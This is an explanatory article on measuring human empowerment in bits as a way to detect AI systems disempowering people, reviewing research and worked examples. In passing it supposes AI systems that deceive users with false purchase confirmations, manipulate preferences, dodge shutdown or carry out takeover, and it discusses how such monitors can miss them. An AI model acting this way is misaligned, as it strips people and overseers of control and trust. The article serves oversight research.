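# Measuring human empowerment to detect disempowerment by AI

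## Why measure people's power instead of the AI's

In AI research, human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next. Researchers usually express it in bits, the unit of information. It is high when a person can bring about many different outcomes and zero when nothing they do makes a difference. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general drive for animals and robots. AI safety researchers have since used it to study disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to shape outcomes as AI systems act among them or in their place.

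Researchers want to measure people's power because nobody can yet reliably tell from the numbers inside an AI system's neural network what it will pursue in a new situation. Developers adjust those numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Prediction is difficult even in toy worlds. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants on grids of twenty-five squares, using objectives they had chosen themselves. They still found it hard to predict when an assistant would harm a third party, because this depended on exactly what it had learned and on how its surroundings changed over time.

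So researchers look for signs that an observer can detect without knowing the AI's goals. One sign is growth in the AI's control over money, machines and influence, which would be useful for almost any ambitious goal. Another is a decline in people's control. One reason to track people's control is that losing it is the underlying concern. An AI could become much more powerful while people also gain power, and many AI systems could together displace people without any one of them becoming powerful.

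### A loss of power, counted in bits

Yang and colleagues mention an AI assistant that keeps a manager's calendar and, to do this well, repeatedly reserves scarce meeting rooms. Suppose the office has four rooms and a colleague, Ana, wants one for three o'clock. Ana and the assistant are both *agents*, meaning that their behaviour changes their surroundings. The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment, here the list of who holds which room. Ana's *actions* are the four requests she can send, one for each room. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state; "ask for the smallest free room" is a policy. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead one looks for the effect of her actions.

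A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. While all four rooms are free, each request leads to a different later state. Somebody who saw only which room Ana ended up with could tell which of four requests she had sent. Singling out one of four possibilities takes two yes-or-no answers, so her requests can carry two bits into the later state. If the assistant takes three of the rooms before she asks, requests for those three all leave Ana in the corridor, and only the request for the last room ends differently. That leaves two distinguishable outcomes, or one bit. Once the assistant holds all four rooms, Ana can still send any of the same requests, but nothing afterwards depends on which one she chooses, so they carry zero bits.

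*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into the later state of its world. If Ana can request any of four free rooms, her empowerment is two bits, even if she always asks for the one by the window. Her actual requests carry no information in that case, because anyone who knows her habit can predict them. Researchers call the information that an agent's actions do carry, given how it behaves, its *effective empowerment*, which never exceeds its empowerment. Yang and colleagues measure effective empowerment.

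How much power an observer finds also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the assistant gives up its surplus rooms at noon. At nine in the morning, an observer who looks one step ahead finds Ana powerless, but one who looks ahead to the afternoon also counts the requests she can send after noon.

### From a drive for robots to a measure of harm

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) and its companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, proposed empowerment as something for an agent to raise *for itself*, not as a way to monitor AI. Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a single quantity that could guide any organism. They argued that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all open up more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly noticed that, other things being equal, the player with more available moves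 is better off. But a plain count of moves is misleading, because several moves may have the same result (as Ana's refused requests do) and one move may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory.

Twelve years later, Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to a person as well as to a robot. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, but a machine does not reliably understand a word like "harm". Salge and Polani proposed replacing the laws with three quantities. They used the robot's own empowerment for self-protection and the person's empowerment for the ban on harm. For obedience they used transfer empowerment, which here measures how much information the person's actions could carry into what the robot senses. In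 one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that acts to raise it will block the laser, but only once the person is near enough to want to pass.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on people in *AvE*. Twenty participants steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site with the help of an AI copilot that could not see where the site was. On average, they landed in 33 per cent of attempts when the copilot was trained partly to raise their empowerment, and in 17 per cent when it was not. The training used an easily computed proxy for empowerment, the spread of positions that the lander reached in ten random trial runs from its current state.

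Yang and colleagues then studied how such help affects other people. Each of their grids holds a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a *bystander*, a person the assistant affects but does not serve. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant and under a *reference policy*, the AI behaviour used as a baseline for measuring gains and losses. Their reference policy was an assistant that moves at random. The bystander lost power in between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it was trained. In the most recent work, which is theoretical, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace the information measure with one based on the goals a person could attain. Their paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, adds this measure up over many people and over time, giving most weight to those with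 least power.

Most of this work uses human empowerment as a *target*, meaning that developers train or program an AI to raise it. A measure is a *gauge* when people only read it. Yang and colleagues used both in one version of their experiment, where they trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment and only measured the bystander's afterwards. Detecting disempowerment requires a gauge, and results about targets apply only partly to gauges.

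Measuring human empowerment avoids some risks of making it an AI's goal. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment term too much weight, their copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and in the worst cases it prevented the landing altogether. Heitzig and Potham expect their own metric to miss some important aspects of power, and they advise against maximizing it fully because an AI that did so might drive the missing aspects to bad values. Measurement alone creates no pressure to maximize the metric, at least until developers begin to choose between AI systems by their scores. The landing experiment is decent evidence that increasing empowerment helps people do what they want, but it didn't test whether someone monitoring empowerment would have spotted a harmful copilot in time.

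### The argument in four premises

People could lose power to AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems outmanoeuvre people and their institutions, perhaps after a period of deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slower route, in which firms, governments and individuals hand over more and more tasks to AI for ordinary reasons such as competition, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This can happen across the economy, culture and the state even if no AI seeks power and each does just what its operators ask. A sudden takeover could in principle be detected by tracking the rising power of the AI systems responsible, but a gradual loss might show up only in measurements of people's own power.

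Put together from these works, the case for a measure on the human side rests on four premises:

1. An AI whose aims conflict with people's aims will reduce what people can bring about.
2. That reduction lowers a quantity that one can define.
3. Observers can estimate this quantity without knowing anyone's goals, the AI's or the people's.
4. The quantity falls early enough for people to act on it.

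The following sections test these premises, and none of them is safe as it stands.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that people and AI systems share a world with limited space and resources, and that people can get in the way. This is plausible, but people's power can also be low for other reasons. In some of Yang and colleagues' grids, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box that only the assistant can move. The assistant learns to leave the box there because the user's goal never appears in that corner, so freeing the bystander would not help the user. The bystander's power stays low even though the assistant has no aim that concerns the bystander. An observer therefore cannot tell from a low reading whether an AI is hostile, indifferent or merely busy. This is a serious limit for anyone trying to catch a scheming system, though it may be tolerable for anyone trying to protect people,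 since the loss is real whatever caused it.

Disagreement about what people lose complicates premise 2. Klyubin and colleagues offer a precise quantity, but Heitzig and Potham object that it has no clear link to attaining goals, which they consider central to power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for disempowerment in transcripts of real conversations with AI assistants, differs more radically. It defines situational disempowerment by whether outcomes fit the person's own values, not by the person's capacities. In one of its examples, a person talking with an assistant is pressured, without noticing, to rank economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. That person may still have every option they had before, in which case a measure of what people *could* do would not change. If the AI's aims conflict with ours, changing what people want might serve those aims better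 than blocking what they can do.

The evidence for premise 3 is better. Du and colleagues picture a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. A robot that guesses the person's goal picks B and opens the wrong door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. They also ran a simulation in which four heavy blocks surround a person at the centre of a grid. An assistant that chose between two candidate goals always succeeded when the true goal was one of the two, but in only 55 per cent of trials when it was not, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. The assistant that raised empowerment succeeded every time without any list of goals. However, the person took longer to reach the goal, averaging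 4.8 steps compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had the true goal among its candidates.

The measure does not require knowing a person's goals, but every version needs a model of how the person's actions lead to outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's version also needs a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have. Computing the measure far ahead in a rich environment is hard, too. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Christoph Salge gave this as the main reason he and Polani had not yet put their method on a real robot. Later work has not looked much further ahead. Yang and colleagues look three steps into the future on their small grids, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large worlds to a follow-up paper.

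Premise 4 has the least support. Salge and Polani say that falling empowerment can warn an agent that it is heading for a state in which it loses control, but they mean a robot that measures its own empowerment, and a robot near a cliff is an easier case than a society. In his interview, Salge describes a counterexample. His group built a computer-game companion that was supposed to protect the player's empowerment as well as its own. If the player had ten health points, the companion did nothing to prevent the loss of the first eight or nine, and it sometimes shot the player itself. The companion's model looked only two or three steps ahead, and over that span a player with one point left could do everything that a player with ten could, so the player's measured empowerment hardly changed until the player was close to death. Salge's group fixed this by making lost health limit what the player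 could do, and he thought a longer horizon would also have worked.

A slow loss of influence could follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so that prosperity hides the shift. Each person's options over the next month or year might look as good as ever, or better. Kulveit and colleagues call for early warning indicators, but they see no outside reference point to measure many of these systems against. They also list as an open research question the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

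## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to outcomes

Counting was enough to find Ana's empowerment in the office example because each request had one certain result. When results are uncertain, we need the general definition, which comes from information theory. Claude Shannon founded that field in 1948 to work out how much information a noisy communication channel can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the message sent, the world as the channel, and what the agent later senses as the message received. On this view, an agent has power to the extent that somebody could work out its actions from their results.

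The definition starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain one is about something before observing it. If each possible outcome s has probability p(s), the entropy of the outcome is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pick among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer could usually guess the result. A certain outcome has none. Learning which action the agent took usually removes some of the uncertainty about the outcome. What remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(S | A), and the amount removed is the *mutual information* between action and outcome:

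I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any set of frequencies could produce, so it depends only on how the world responds to actions. Empowerment is this capacity for sequences of actions. For an agent in state s and a horizon of n steps,

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is the state after n steps and the maximum runs over all ways of spreading probability across the possible action sequences. To compute it, one tries each way of spreading the probability, works out how much the chosen sequence would reveal about the state n steps later, and keeps the largest figure. As Du and colleagues point out, these probabilities serve only the calculation and never generate the agent's behaviour.

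The channel must also be causal. Suppose an assistant predicts from Ana's diary which of two rooms she will request, books that room, and deletes her request unread. If the predictions are always right, her requests match her rooms perfectly, and the mutual information computed from the office logs could be a full bit. Yet if she asked for the other room on a whim, she would still get the one the assistant had booked. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, therefore require the probability of each outcome to come from intervention, which means setting the action and observing what follows. By that standard, Ana's empowerment here is zero. Logs of past behaviour are enough only when nothing else, such as the diary, could have influenced both the request and the result.

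### Counting what a person can reach

When Ana's actions fully determine the outcome, H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which she can arrange by choosing each one with equal probability. With N distinguishable outcomes, the maximum is log₂ N bits.

Suppose Ana stands in a corridor with four doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the AI that runs the building locks one door, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it instead opens a fifth door into a room she could already enter, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because her being in that room doesn't show which of its two doors she used.

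Because of the logarithm, locking one room reduces a person's empowerment more when they have few options. The loss is about 0.01 bits when going from 100 rooms to 99, 0.42 bits from four to three, and 1 bit from two to one.

The figure of 1.58 bits depends on the convention that the locked door no longer counts among Ana's actions. If she can still push it and stay in the corridor, and the observer counts "in the corridor" as an outcome, there are four different results and she still has 2 bits. The office example used this second way of counting, since a refused request left her in the corridor. Her empowerment there is still 2 bits with three rooms free and 1.58 bits with two, so the measure does not register the loss of the first room to the assistant.

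### An AI that carries out the choice imperfectly

Ana chooses between two suppliers, and an AI purchasing agent places the order. If the agent always obeys, her empowerment is 1 bit. If it reverses her choice at random 10 per cent of the time, the outcome is as uncertain as the lopsided coin above, whichever supplier she picks, so H(S | A) is 0.47. The error rate is the same for both suppliers, so she conveys most by picking each equally often, which makes H(S) equal to 1. Her empowerment is then 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Reversing one order in ten removes almost half the bit because nobody can tell from the result which orders were reversed.

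An AI could also ignore her half the time and buy from a fixed default supplier. If she picks the default, she always gets it, but if she picks the other supplier, she gets it only half the time. Suppose she picks the other supplier with probability q, so that it gets the order with probability q/2. Picking that supplier leaves one bit of uncertainty about the result, and picking the default leaves none, so the mutual information is the entropy of an event with probability q/2, minus q. It peaks at q = 0.4, where it is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits, slightly more than the 0.31 bits from an even split. For larger problems, researchers find the peak with an iterative algorithm.

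These figures depend on which orders go wrong as well as how many. If Ana picks each supplier equally often, the AI with the default gets a quarter of her orders wrong. An AI that reversed a quarter of her choices at random would make just as many mistakes but leave her only 0.19 bits. With the default, an order goes to the other supplier only if she asked for it, whereas with random reversals either result could follow from either choice.

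Noise can also come from other people and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a dungeon game that tried to keep its own empowerment high. It treated everything the player might do as equally likely, including shooting it, so it stayed out of the player's line of fire. When its programmers had it assume that the player would not kill it, it became less inclined to flee. The new assumption changed the companion's estimate of its own empowerment, even though the player was the same. Similarly, an observer's measurement of a person's empowerment around an AI depends on the observer's model of what the AI will do.

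Channel capacity also penalizes noise more heavily than the person affected might. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a position with two reliable outcomes to one with three outcomes that the agent sometimes misses. Suppose each of the three attempts succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other two outcomes with equal odds. The three unreliable options then have a capacity of 0.66 bits, and the two reliable ones have a capacity of 1 bit. But suppose also that each outcome's value to the person is drawn independently from the same bell curve, and that the person learns these values before choosing. On average, the best of the three unreliable options is then worth 0.59 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of the two reliable ones.

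Ji and colleagues nevertheless prove a link between the two in worlds with a finite number of states and goals that favour no state in advance. There, the information an agent's options carry sets a minimum on what it can expect to gain by picking the best option once it learns the goal. This is only a minimum, so a higher reading does not always mean a better position. They also show that if the goals favour some states over others, an agent can have a great deal of information and gain almost nothing from it.

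### An AI that always does the opposite

If the purchasing agent reverses *every* choice, Ana's empowerment is again 1 bit, because her pick determines the outcome and H(S | A) is zero. As the rate of reversal rises from 0 to one half, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, and it returns to 1 bit as the rate rises from one half to 1. An AI that reverses nine choices in ten leaves her 0.53 bits, the same as one that reverses one in ten.

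This looks like a serious flaw in a measure of disempowerment, since an AI that always did the opposite of what people asked would register as harmless. The defence is that a person who knows about the reversal can ask for the opposite of what they want. Sailors control a boat this way when they push the tiller left to turn right.

The defence fails if Ana does not know which rule the purchasing agent follows. Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows which situation it is in from the empowerment of one that does not, and the second can never be higher than the first. Suppose the purchasing agent is either fully obedient or fully contrary, with even odds. If Ana knew which, she would have 1 bit of empowerment in either case, and so 1 bit on average. If she cannot tell, each pick leads to each supplier half the time, and her empowerment is zero. Over a single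 choice, not knowing which fixed rule the agent follows reduces her empowerment as much as random errors at the same rate would. For example, if the chance of a contrary agent is one in ten, she has 0.53 bits, the same as with an obedient agent that gets one order in ten wrong at random.

So the full bit is the right answer only for a person who knows about the reversal. The same formula gives the right answer for a person who doesn't, provided the calculation uses what that person knows about the AI. It is easy to use an outsider's knowledge by mistake. Salge and Polani, for instance, assume that the agent has already acquired an accurate model of what its actions do. That assumption fails for the people around an AI that hides what it is doing.

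Ana could find out with a single test order if the purchasing agent reversed every order. If it switched unpredictably between obeying and reversing, she couldn't use a test to predict what it would do with the next order, and her empowerment would stay at zero. The measure therefore handles reversal reasonably well, provided that the observer has modelled what the person knows. However, it doesn't account for whether people get what they *want*. Ana's first few orders would go to the wrong supplier even if she soon learned to compensate.

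### What a person could do and what a person does

All the figures so far assume that Ana makes her choices in whatever way conveys the most information. Effective empowerment is calculated from her actual behaviour instead. Suppose the purchasing agent obeys perfectly and she picks the same one of two suppliers 90 per cent of the time. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because she could pick either supplier at will, but her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, the entropy of her actual choices.

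*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adopts effective empowerment partly because researchers can usually collect samples of how people behave now but not of how they might behave under some better policy. Effective empowerment also concentrates on the outcomes that people do pursue. Ji and colleagues call the maximum *potential* empowerment and trace the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis. They illustrate it with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that seeks potential empowerment goes to the summit, where it could take any route down, while one that raises its effective empowerment sets off down different routes.

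The two quantities disagree most when people stop choosing.

| Ana's situation | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| She can pick either supplier and uses each half the time | 1 | 1 |
| She can pick either and uses the same one nine times in ten | 1 | 0.47 |
| She can pick either and always uses the same one | 1 | 0 |
| The AI removes the supplier she never uses | 0 | 0 |

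If Ana slides from the first situation to the third, perhaps because she has got used to accepting whatever the AI suggests, her effective empowerment falls to zero while her empowerment stays the same. If the AI then removes the option she never used, her empowerment also falls to zero, and her effective empowerment stays at zero. An observer who tracked only empowerment would notice nothing until the AI removed the option, when Ana could no longer change her mind. One who tracked only effective empowerment would miss that removal.

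*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the fact that effective empowerment can never exceed the entropy of a person's choices. Under some assumptions, its method amounts to training an assistant to complete text that was already predictable, since writing such text gives a person little influence over what follows. This is a sensible way to save typing, but the same limit makes disempowerment harder to detect, because the more predictable a person's decisions are, the less the measure changes when an AI takes them over.

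Effective empowerment can also raise false alarms. If Ana sticks with one supplier because it is the best, her score is as low as if she had stopped paying attention. Somebody who tossed a coin for every order would score a full bit. Empowerment has the opposite weakness of counting options that nobody would use. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to have the option of jumping off a cliff although it would never jump. By the same reasoning, an AI that fenced off the cliff would lower people's empowerment, but it would not change the effective empowerment of anyone who was never going to jump.

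Many papers use "empowerment" for both the maximum and the unmaximized quantity, so readers have to check which one a paper means. Du and colleagues define it as the maximum. Yang and colleagues use the word for the unmaximized quantity, and they cite Du and colleagues among the earlier work that used it. They also illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They say the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of the maximum but not of the unmaximized quantity, because a key the agent never uses adds nothing to the information in its actual behaviour.

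Because of this difference, their main result shows that the bystander's usual behaviour had less influence on what happened. It does not directly show how much the bystander *could* still have done by behaving differently.

### How far ahead to look

An observer who has settled on one of the two quantities must still choose a horizon, the number of steps ahead at which to measure it. This choice can determine whether an intervention counts as empowering or disempowering. Suppose Ana is walking through a building and must go through a door at every step. She can start in a hall with four doors to four rooms, where each room's only exit leads to the same courtyard, or in a passage whose single door leads to a lobby with eight doors to eight rooms. Her empowerment in the hall is 2 bits one step ahead and 0 two steps ahead, while in the passage it is 0 one step ahead and 3 bits two steps ahead.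 An AI that diverts her from the hall to the passage therefore reduces her empowerment by 2 bits at a horizon of one step and increases it by 3 bits at a horizon of two.

Ji and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated room with a narrow opening in the middle. They let the process stop at random, with the same chance at each step, instead of fixing the number of steps. When it stopped after one step on average, the most empowered squares in one version of the room were at the centres of its two halves. When it stopped after nineteen on average, the most empowered place was the opening between them.

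Measuring empowerment over too few steps can hide an agent's confinement. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that an agent in a room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. In the grid world of Klyubin and colleagues, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, both agents could reach five squares in one step, so each would have an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In ten steps, the agent in the field could reach 221 squares, or 7.79 bits, while an agent starting in the middle of a three-by-three room could reach only nine, or 3.17 bits.

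A very long horizon causes a different problem, because every position can end up with the same empowerment. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of a hundred squares, the best-placed squares had clearly more empowerment than the worst-placed at horizons of one, two, five and ten steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani observe that at a hundred steps an agent could reach every square from every other, so every position would have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Adding walls that made most journeys several times longer would not change this value, as long as each square stayed within a hundred steps of all the others.

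Empowerment also does not always converge as the horizon grows. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) constructs a case in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Similarly, a worker who goes to one of two sites every morning and returns to the same depot every evening would have 1 bit of empowerment after an odd number of half-days and none after an even number. The same paper gives two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, even though one allows the agent more control over its path. The usual form of empowerment misses this difference because it counts only the agent's final state. Klyubin and colleagues leave room for fixing this by replacing the final state with the whole series of states along the way.

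### What counts as a different outcome

An observer must also decide which outcomes to treat as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but if the feeling of the moving hand matters too, the results differ and the agent gains one bit of empowerment.

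The measure becomes useless if the state is described in too much detail. When the assistant holds all four meeting rooms, Ana's empowerment is zero, but each of her requests still leaves a different email in her outbox. If the observer includes the outbox in the state, her empowerment returns to 2 bits and stays there whatever the assistant does. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the general problem: an agent that senses every action it has ever taken can tell all its action sequences apart, so its empowerment is the same everywhere.

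This problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have arbitrarily many distinguishable options, and so arbitrarily high empowerment, even when all of them lead to nearly the same place. If an AI let Ana choose among a hundred temperatures between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, she would have 6.64 bits of empowerment, over three times what she gets from a choice of four rooms. The number of bits is meaningful for people only if the observer first excludes the differences that don't matter to them, and the observer can't tell from the formula which those are.

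A related decision is whether to count effects that the person cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues ended the channel at the agent's senses. In one of their simulations, an agent on an open grid had 5.93 bits of empowerment at a horizon of five steps. When they added a box that the agent could push and see, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could tell apart journeys that ended on the same square but left the box in different places. When the agent could still push the box but not see it, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

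Ending the channel at the agent's senses makes sense for an agent that uses empowerment to guide itself, but it is risky for an observer trying to detect disempowerment. Suppose the purchasing agent shows Ana a confirmation that matches whichever supplier she picked, but always buys from the supplier it prefers. If she only ever sees the confirmation, a channel ending at her senses gives her 1 bit of empowerment, even though her choice has no effect on the purchase. A channel ending at the actual purchase gives her 0 bits. A measure meant to detect deceptive systems should therefore use a channel that ends at outcomes in the world, as Yang and colleagues do by taking the state of the whole grid as the outcome.

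Finally, the usual definition assumes *open-loop* control, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing anything along the way. Under *closed-loop* control, the agent can react as it goes. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the purchasing agent will obey Ana or reverse her choice, and a lamp then shows her which. If she must commit to her order the night before, she has no empowerment, because each pick leads to each supplier half the time. If she can look at the lamp first, she has one bit of empowerment, because she can choose the order that leads to the supplier she wants.

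Salge, Glackin and Polani expected the distinction to matter little in most settings, though they also report an example by Capdepuy in which feedback raised empowerment. It probably matters more for people than for agents in a maze, because much of what people achieve depends on noticing that something has gone wrong and changing course. Ji and colleagues allow for this by replacing fixed action sequences with "skills", which are rules for reacting to whatever the agent finds. Measuring empowerment this way takes far more computation, because there are many more such rules than fixed sequences of actions.

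## Measures that count options and attainable goals

Channel capacity doesn't measure whether the outcomes a person can bring about are worth having, or whether she gets the one she intended. Economists and AI researchers have proposed measures based instead on the options a person has or the goals she could attain.

The corridor with four doors can test all of these measures. Suppose the doors lead to a library, a workshop, a canteen and a flooded cellar, and the AI that runs the building locks the workshop and keeps the key. As before, Ana's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but it would fall by the same amount if the AI instead locked the cellar, which nobody wants to enter.

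### Option value and freedom of choice

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who picks a set of options now and a single item from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its parts, and he allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone. Somebody who already knows what she will want gains nothing from the combination, because one of the two sets contains it anyway. Somebody who is unsure can gain. As the economist Sadowski writes Kreps's result, the value of a set A is

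V(A) = Σ p(s) max uₛ(x),

where the sum runs over the tastes s that she might turn out to have, p(s) is the weight of each taste, and the maximum picks out the option x in A that is worth most to her under that taste.

*Option value* is the worth of keeping choices open before knowing which will be needed, and it can distinguish a harmful lock from a harmless one. Suppose Ana is equally likely to need the library, the workshop or the canteen on any given day. The room she needs is worth 10 to her, any other dry room is worth 4, and the cellar is worth nothing. With every door open, she always gets the room she needs, so the set of rooms is worth 10. Locking the workshop leaves her with a room worth 4 on an average of one day in three, which lowers the expected value to 8. Locking the cellar leaves it at 10.

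To calculate it, though, an observer needs to know what Ana might want and how much. Asking her may not be enough, since the economists Ahn and Sarver show that Kreps's framework also allows for people who completely overlook some of their future tastes. If Ana doesn't foresee taking up carpentry, she won't value the workshop.

Option value also treats freedom only as a means to good things. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) distinguishes this instrumental role from the value of being free to choose for its own sake. If freedom matters in itself, we need a way to compare amounts of it. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that the only ranking consistent with three plausible axioms is by number of options. The axioms are that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding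 the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other. A person confined to the library is then as free as one confined to the canteen. If the AI opens the workshop to both, they remain equally free, and repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size tie.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule naive. Ana's count falls from four to three whether the AI locks the workshop or the cellar. Sen objected that options a person has no reason to want should not add to her freedom just because there are more of them. The axioms cannot accommodate his objection, because they imply that Ana is as free when confined to the cellar as when confined to the library.

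Worthless options are hard to exclude. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions that ought to hold if freedom of choice is valuable in itself. One, which is close to Sen's objection, is that an extra option adds no value if every rational person must rank it below those already available. Another is that an extra option never reduces the value. The paper gives a counter-example showing that the five conditions cannot all be true, although each looks reasonable.

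### Penalties built around the AI's own reach

AI researchers arrived at option counts while working on side effects. A robot that only gets credit for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk round a vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the robot's reward when its actions put states of the world out of reach. For the current state s and a baseline state b, which is how things would have stood if the robot had done nothing, the penalty is proportional to

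(1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the robot is already in state x, 0 if it cannot get there, and something in between that shrinks with the number of steps it needs. In an undiscounted version, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

In one test, a robot on a grid had to move a box to reach its goal. The quickest route jammed the box permanently in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot could restore the baseline state, failed to prevent the jam. Neither push was fully reversible, so both received the maximum penalty. With relative reachability, the robot took the longer route because jamming the box makes many more states unreachable.

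Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with attainable rewards. Their penalty for an action a is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of reward i the AI could go on to collect after taking the action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The rewards need not have anything to do with the AI's task. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects, presumably because breaking things gets in the way of many different aims at once. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one reward for each state, except that it ignores increases. Turner and colleagues penalize increases too, because an AI that dodges being switched off *gains* ability compared with one that does nothing and lets it happen.

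Both penalties concern what the AI can bring about. When the AI locks the workshop and keeps the key, it can still produce any state it could produce before, including the one in which Ana is inside at the bench. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore registers no loss, and attainable utility changes only slightly, because of the extra step of unlocking the door. If the AI welded the door shut, both penalties would be substantial. The penalties protect the designers' chance to correct the AI's instructions later and still get what they want from it. A person who could do nothing without the AI's permission might lose nothing by either measure. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about their bystanders, who can lose influence over what happens while every state remains accessible through somebody else's actions. Neither team set out to measure people's power, so this is not a criticism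 of the penalties as safeguards against side effects.

Relative reachability counts the loss of an old option even when a new one replaces it, a feature still worth borrowing for a measure of people's power. Suppose the AI locks the workshop and opens a storeroom in its place. Ana can still reach four rooms, so both her empowerment and a plain count of her options stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment misses swaps of this kind. Applied to Ana's reach instead of the AI's, with the five rooms as the possible states, their formula would show a loss of one fifth, because gaining the storeroom doesn't cancel losing the workshop. The same rule prevents the formula from registering improvements. The formula also treats every state alike, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about reaching them. Calculating it exactly requires comparing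 all pairs of states, which is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

### Counting another agent's choices

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) counts the options of the agent that the AI is supposed to help, called the leader, instead of the AI's own. Its *discrete choice* measure is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps, given its usual behaviour. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of those states, so a state the leader rarely visits adds little. *Immediate choice* covers only one step and assumes that every action leads to a different state, so it equals the entropy of the leader's next action.

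If Ana uses the four rooms equally often, her entropic choice falls from 2 bits to 1.58 when the AI locks the workshop. If she spends every day in the library, it is zero both before and after the workshop is locked. In both cases it equals her effective empowerment, as it always does when actions have certain results, but the two measures differ when results are uncertain. If a faulty mechanism sent Ana into a random room whichever door she picked, she would have 2 bits of entropic choice and no effective empowerment. Franzmeyer and colleagues condition their measure on the helper's actions, so the helper cannot raise it simply by behaving unpredictably, but randomness from any other source still counts as choice. A considerable advantage for monitoring real people is that the measure needs only a record of where the leader goes. An observer need not know which actions were available or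 have a simulator in which to try them.

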